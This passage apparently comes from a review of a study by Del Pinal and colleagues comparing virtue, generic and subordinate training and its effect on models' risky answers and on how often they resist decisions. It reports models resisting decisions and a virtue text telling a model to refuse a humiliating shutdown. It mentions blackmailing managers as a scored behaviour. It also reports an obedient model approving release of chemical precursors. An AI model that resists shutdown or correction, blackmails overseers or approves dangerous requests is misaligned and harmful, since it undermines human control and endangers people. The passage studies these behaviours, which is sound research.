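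Del Pinal and colleagues also looked for a dose-response trend by taking a Mistral-7B model trained on the generic constitution and adding up to 1,000 examples of one kind, half of them ordinary helpful ones. They report that virtue examples made risky answers more common, subordinate examples made them less common, and additional generic examples had no significant effect.

With a second set of instructions for the judge, the contrast between virtue and generic examples was much weaker, and the difference between their trends was not statistically significant. The full dose multiplied the odds of a risky answer by 1.43 for virtue examples, 1.23 for generic examples and 0.32 for subordinate examples. A model that starts with 46% risky answers would therefore end at about 55% with virtue examples, 51% with generic examples and 21% with subordinate examples. The evidence that subordinate examples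 reduce risky answers is much stronger than the evidence that virtue examples increase them.

### Do the results support the title?

Del Pinal and colleagues interpret their results as two trade-offs. They argue that a rational agent can flourish only if it has some independence and self-respect, so if AI systems can have well-being, training them to be subordinate might harm them. Training them to be virtuous would protect that well-being but make a very powerful AI harder to control. Subordination also puts people at risk, because an obedient system is easier to misuse.

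The simulated jobs strongly support the second trade-off, at least for Qwen. The evidence for the claim in the title is much weaker. On Qwen, neither virtue model gave risky answers or resisted decisions more often than the control. On a third model, Mistral-Large, training on the virtue articles lowered the rate of risky answers from 60.3% to 51.1% and the rate of resisted decisions from 51.6% to 42.5%. Virtue training looks dangerous mainly in comparison with subordinate training, which lowered both rates further.

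Conversations in which a user puts pressure on the model are the exception. In these, the model trained on the ten articles scored 5.95 for resistance, compared with 4.83 for the control. Of the five subjects tested, this was the only one to show a significant rise on its own. The articles instruct the model to evaluate every instruction, to resist being shaped by approval, and to refuse a shutdown meant to humiliate it. The test did not include the minimal constitution, so the rise may come from these specific instructions, and "be virtuous" alone might not produce it.

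The scoring also counts some harmless behaviour as risky, such as wishing to be more creative or asking managers to reconsider a decision. It puts such requests to managers in the same broad category as blackmailing them. An employee who argued against a bad plan and then accepted the outcome would score badly. To measure danger, the researchers would need to report how often models used threats, deception or sabotage after people had rejected their objections.

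Del Pinal and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't show what goals a powerful AI would have or how it would treat people. They also note that a person with authority could use an obedient AI to build biological weapons, which would be a different kind of existential risk. In the simulated jobs, the subordinate Qwen model approved 69.6% of requests to release a shipment of chemical precursors, compared with 3.3% for the model trained on the ten virtue articles and 7.1% for the one trained on "be virtuous" and its paraphrases.
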